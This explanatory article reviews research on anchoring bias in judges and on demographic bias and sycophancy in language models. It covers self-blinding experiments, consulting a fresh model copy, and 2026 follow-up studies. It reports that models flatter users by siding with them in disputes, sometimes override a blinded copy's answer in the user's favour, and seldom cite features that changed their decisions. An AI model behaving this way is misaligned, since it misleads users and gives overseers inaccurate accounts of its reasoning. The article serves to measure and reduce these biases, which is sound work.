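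Courts often ask people to disregard information. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reviews dozens of experiments on whether mock jurors can do this, with very mixed results. In one, by Kassin and Sommers, students read about a murder case with weak evidence, and 24% found the defendant guilty. That rose to 79% among students who also read about a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself. When the judge excluded the recording because the police had no warrant, 55% found him guilty, but when the judge excluded it because it was inaudible, only 24% did. People may therefore be able to disregard information when they believe it is worthless, though random anchors can influence them even then.

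Wistrich and colleagues also found that real judges had difficulty disregarding a numerical anchor, a demand they had learned about in settlement talks. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports that in one such study, knowing the figure increased awards by 172%, even though the researchers had reminded the judges to ignore it.

### Measuring bias in a single decision

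Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models are any better than people at imagining that they don't know something. They used two older models, the small Qwen2.5-7B and the much more capable GPT-4.1. Their first experiment covered 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with "yes" always the favourable answer. They wrote each case for two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they".

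This comparison requires prompts that differ only in the biasing information. Christian and Mazor took their cases from an existing dataset, in which a language model had written each version separately. After they removed the words for race, 91% of the sets of prompts that should have been identical still differed. So they wrote one template for each case and filled in the race, gender and pronouns.

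They measured each answer by subtracting the model's logit (its raw score) for no from its logit for yes, which gives the logarithm of the odds:

response = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [P(yes) ÷ P(no)]

A response of 0 means that yes and no are equally likely. The difference between a model's responses with and without race and gender information measures how much that information affected the decision.

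| Instruction | Average distance from blind response, Qwen | Average distance from blind response, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 3.85 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 47. That would raise a 50% chance of yes to 98%, but it would lower a 99.995% chance (10 logits) only to 99.8%. The averages therefore don't show how many decisions changed.

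### Why the instructions moved answers further away

Every instruction moved answers further from the blind response, and asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Yet the instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. Both results are possible because an instruction can make a model treat two groups more alike while changing its answers to both.

In an invented example, a model's blind response to a loan application, given without the applicant's gender, is 1 logit, or a 73% chance of approval. When the prompt includes gender, the response is 1.5 for a woman and 0.5 for a man. When the prompt also tells the model to ignore gender, the response is 4 for both, or a 98% chance of approval. The instruction removes the gap between the groups but increases the average distance from the blind response from 0.5 to 3 logits.

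Something similar happened in the experiment, where the instruction to ignore race and gender made both models more likely to say yes than when they were blind to both. Biases in different cases can also cancel out in an average. On one scholarship application, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits by default but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing. The average differences didn't disappear completely either, since both models still favoured Black applicants under the first three instructions in the table.

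Part of the increase in distance may come from the extra wording of the instructions rather than from race or gender, because the blind prompts seem to have had only the plain request for an answer. Adding each instruction to the blind prompts would show how large this effect was. Even so, the instructions failed to restore the blind answers.

The redacted version is the most informative failure. Christian and Mazor wrote the redaction themselves and inserted it as if the model had written it, so a poor redaction doesn't explain the result. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were further from the blind ones than with no instruction. The original text remained in the context, where it could still affect the answer.

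### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor next gave the models a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returned its reply. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing either, Qwen used it in 8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 35%. Both models hardly ever used it when told not to discriminate.

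The models often redacted badly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but under the instruction to ignore, 33% of its calls still contained gendered pronouns. For Qwen, the figure was 78%. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

To test whether the models would use a good blind answer, the researchers supplied one. They recorded how often each model said yes after its copy had said yes and after it had said no, then combined these rates:

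P(yes) = b × P(yes | copy said yes) + (1 − b) × P(yes | copy said no)

where b is the copy's own probability of yes. If b is 80%, and the model says yes 97% of the time after a yes and 10% of the time after a no, the result is 79.6%, almost the same as the blind answer. Both models mostly followed their copies. With each of the three instructions, their answers were closer to the blind ones than they had been by default, and the researchers found no significant bias for or against any group.

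This result assumes a correct redaction, so a model that had to write its own redaction would probably do worse. An operator who already has a correctly redacted prompt could also use the copy's answer directly, without showing it to a model that has seen the biasing information. The tool would be most useful when the model has to decide for itself what to hide, which these models did poorly.

### When a model overrides its copy

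The second experiment used 60 disputes, such as an argument between roommates about washing up. Every prompt contained both people's accounts and asked which side the model would take. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

Switching which side of a dispute the user was on moved the response by 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. If the dispute were otherwise evenly balanced, a 9.3-logit shift would give GPT-4.1 about a 99% chance of siding with the user, whichever side that was. Instructions barely reduced this bias in Qwen. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person by 5.9 logits, an overcorrection like the one Bhalla and Gligorić saw in Claude Haiku.

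In the blind version, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen followed its copy 94% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 89% when it didn't. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 83% and 76%. Sycophancy was much lower than with instructions alone, but it remained significant.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had the blind answer and overrode it in the user's favour. This is possible, but the difference in rates is weak evidence of intent. A model that gave some weight to the blind copy's answer and some to its own biased view would also follow the copy more often when the two agreed. People who discount advice behave similarly. The procedure does leave a record, so an operator can see when the final answer differs from the blind one and investigate why.

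### Applying the method to a numerical anchor

Christian and Mazor didn't test numerical anchors, but their approach would be easy to adapt. Suppose someone asks a model how many people visit a small museum each day, and the prompt mentions the number 500. The operator could:

1. Remove the number and everything that depends on it, including any comparison question and the model's reply to it.
2. Ask the remaining question 20 times, each time in a new context.
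3. Ask the original question 20 times and compare the averages.

If the blind average is 200 and the original average is 260, the number has raised the average answer by 60. If the answers in each set have a standard deviation of 40, the difference has a standard error of about 13, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The anchoring index usually needs a high and a low anchor, but this comparison measures the effect of the one number that was in the prompt.

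An operator may have to remove more than the number. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' grading experiment, other details, such as the statement that the text was a revision, may also have lowered the grades.

The comparison also can't show whether the model should have changed its answer. If 500 came from a random-number generator, the answer should have stayed at 200. If it came from a colleague whose errors are typically twice as large as the model's and independent of them, 500 should get a weight of 0.2, and the best answer is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 500 = 260, which is the answer the model gave. In that case, using the blind answer would discard useful information. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they reduced sycophancy.

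The operator can avoid this loss by getting the blind estimate first and combining it with the cue afterwards. But choosing how much weight to give each requires some record of how accurate the model and the source have been. The spread of the 20 answers can't replace that record, because a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time. And when the cue is the only information available, as with the invented quantities that gpt-oss-120b was asked about, a blind copy has nothing to base an estimate on.

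Consistency training changes how a model responds to cues in later conversations, but blinding affects only the current answer. An operator can therefore hide a random number from the model in one case and keep an expert's estimate in the next.

### Follow-ups from 2026

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of a fresh context. The study used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and debatable claims such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". In one condition, the model turned the claim into a question and answered it in the same conversation. In another, one model turned the claim into a question and a second model, which saw only the question, answered it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded all the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. In the table, a lower estimate means less sycophancy.

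| Treatment | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrite as a question, same conversation | 0.16 |
| Rewrite as a question, fresh context | −0.55 |

Rewriting in the same conversation helped in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, whereas Christian and Mazor's redacted version moved answers further from the blind ones. The measures differ, though, since the first experiment graded how sycophantic a reply was and the second measured how close it was to a blind answer. Both experiments suggest it is better to keep the original wording out of the context altogether.

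Other researchers have tried to find out what to remove. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and suggest features that might affect decisions. Their software then rewrote many more applications to add or remove each feature, and looked for features that affected the tested model's decisions but that the model seldom gave as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

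An effect that small can't be detected in any one application, and the researchers needed 2,500 applications to measure it. The search can also find only features that a model suggests. A similar search could probably find a strong anchor from far fewer cases, if the anchoring number was among the suggestions.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single odd response. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new responses to see which edit makes the behaviour disappear. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, which is reasonable for an important decision but too much for every routine one.

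Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models got better at this. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, although the training had not targeted that skill. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the effects of the edits equally well, so the models showed no sign of special access to their own workings. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to give explanations that help others predict their answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 on more general ones. For now, removing the hint and running the model again is more reliable than asking the model what would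 happen.

### How this differs from blinding people

People also use blinding. In masked peer review, an editor removes the authors' names before the reviewer reads the paper. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, suggests that judges can avoid some of the influence of anchors by not being exposed to them. Someone has to arrange this in advance, because a judge who has heard a settlement demand can't forget it at will. A court could give the trial to another judge, but that judge might differ from the first in many other ways.

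After a model has seen a cue, the operator can give a fresh copy the same task without the cue and compare the two answers. However, the copy has all the model's other biases, while a second person may make different mistakes. Redaction can also fail with both people and models because the remaining text can reveal what was removed. A reviewer may recognise an author's style, and a model may infer an applicant's race from a neighbourhood or a school.

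Often the operator can remove the anchor without needing a copy or a comparison. For example, a company that uses a model to grade writing can leave the earlier scores out of the prompt.
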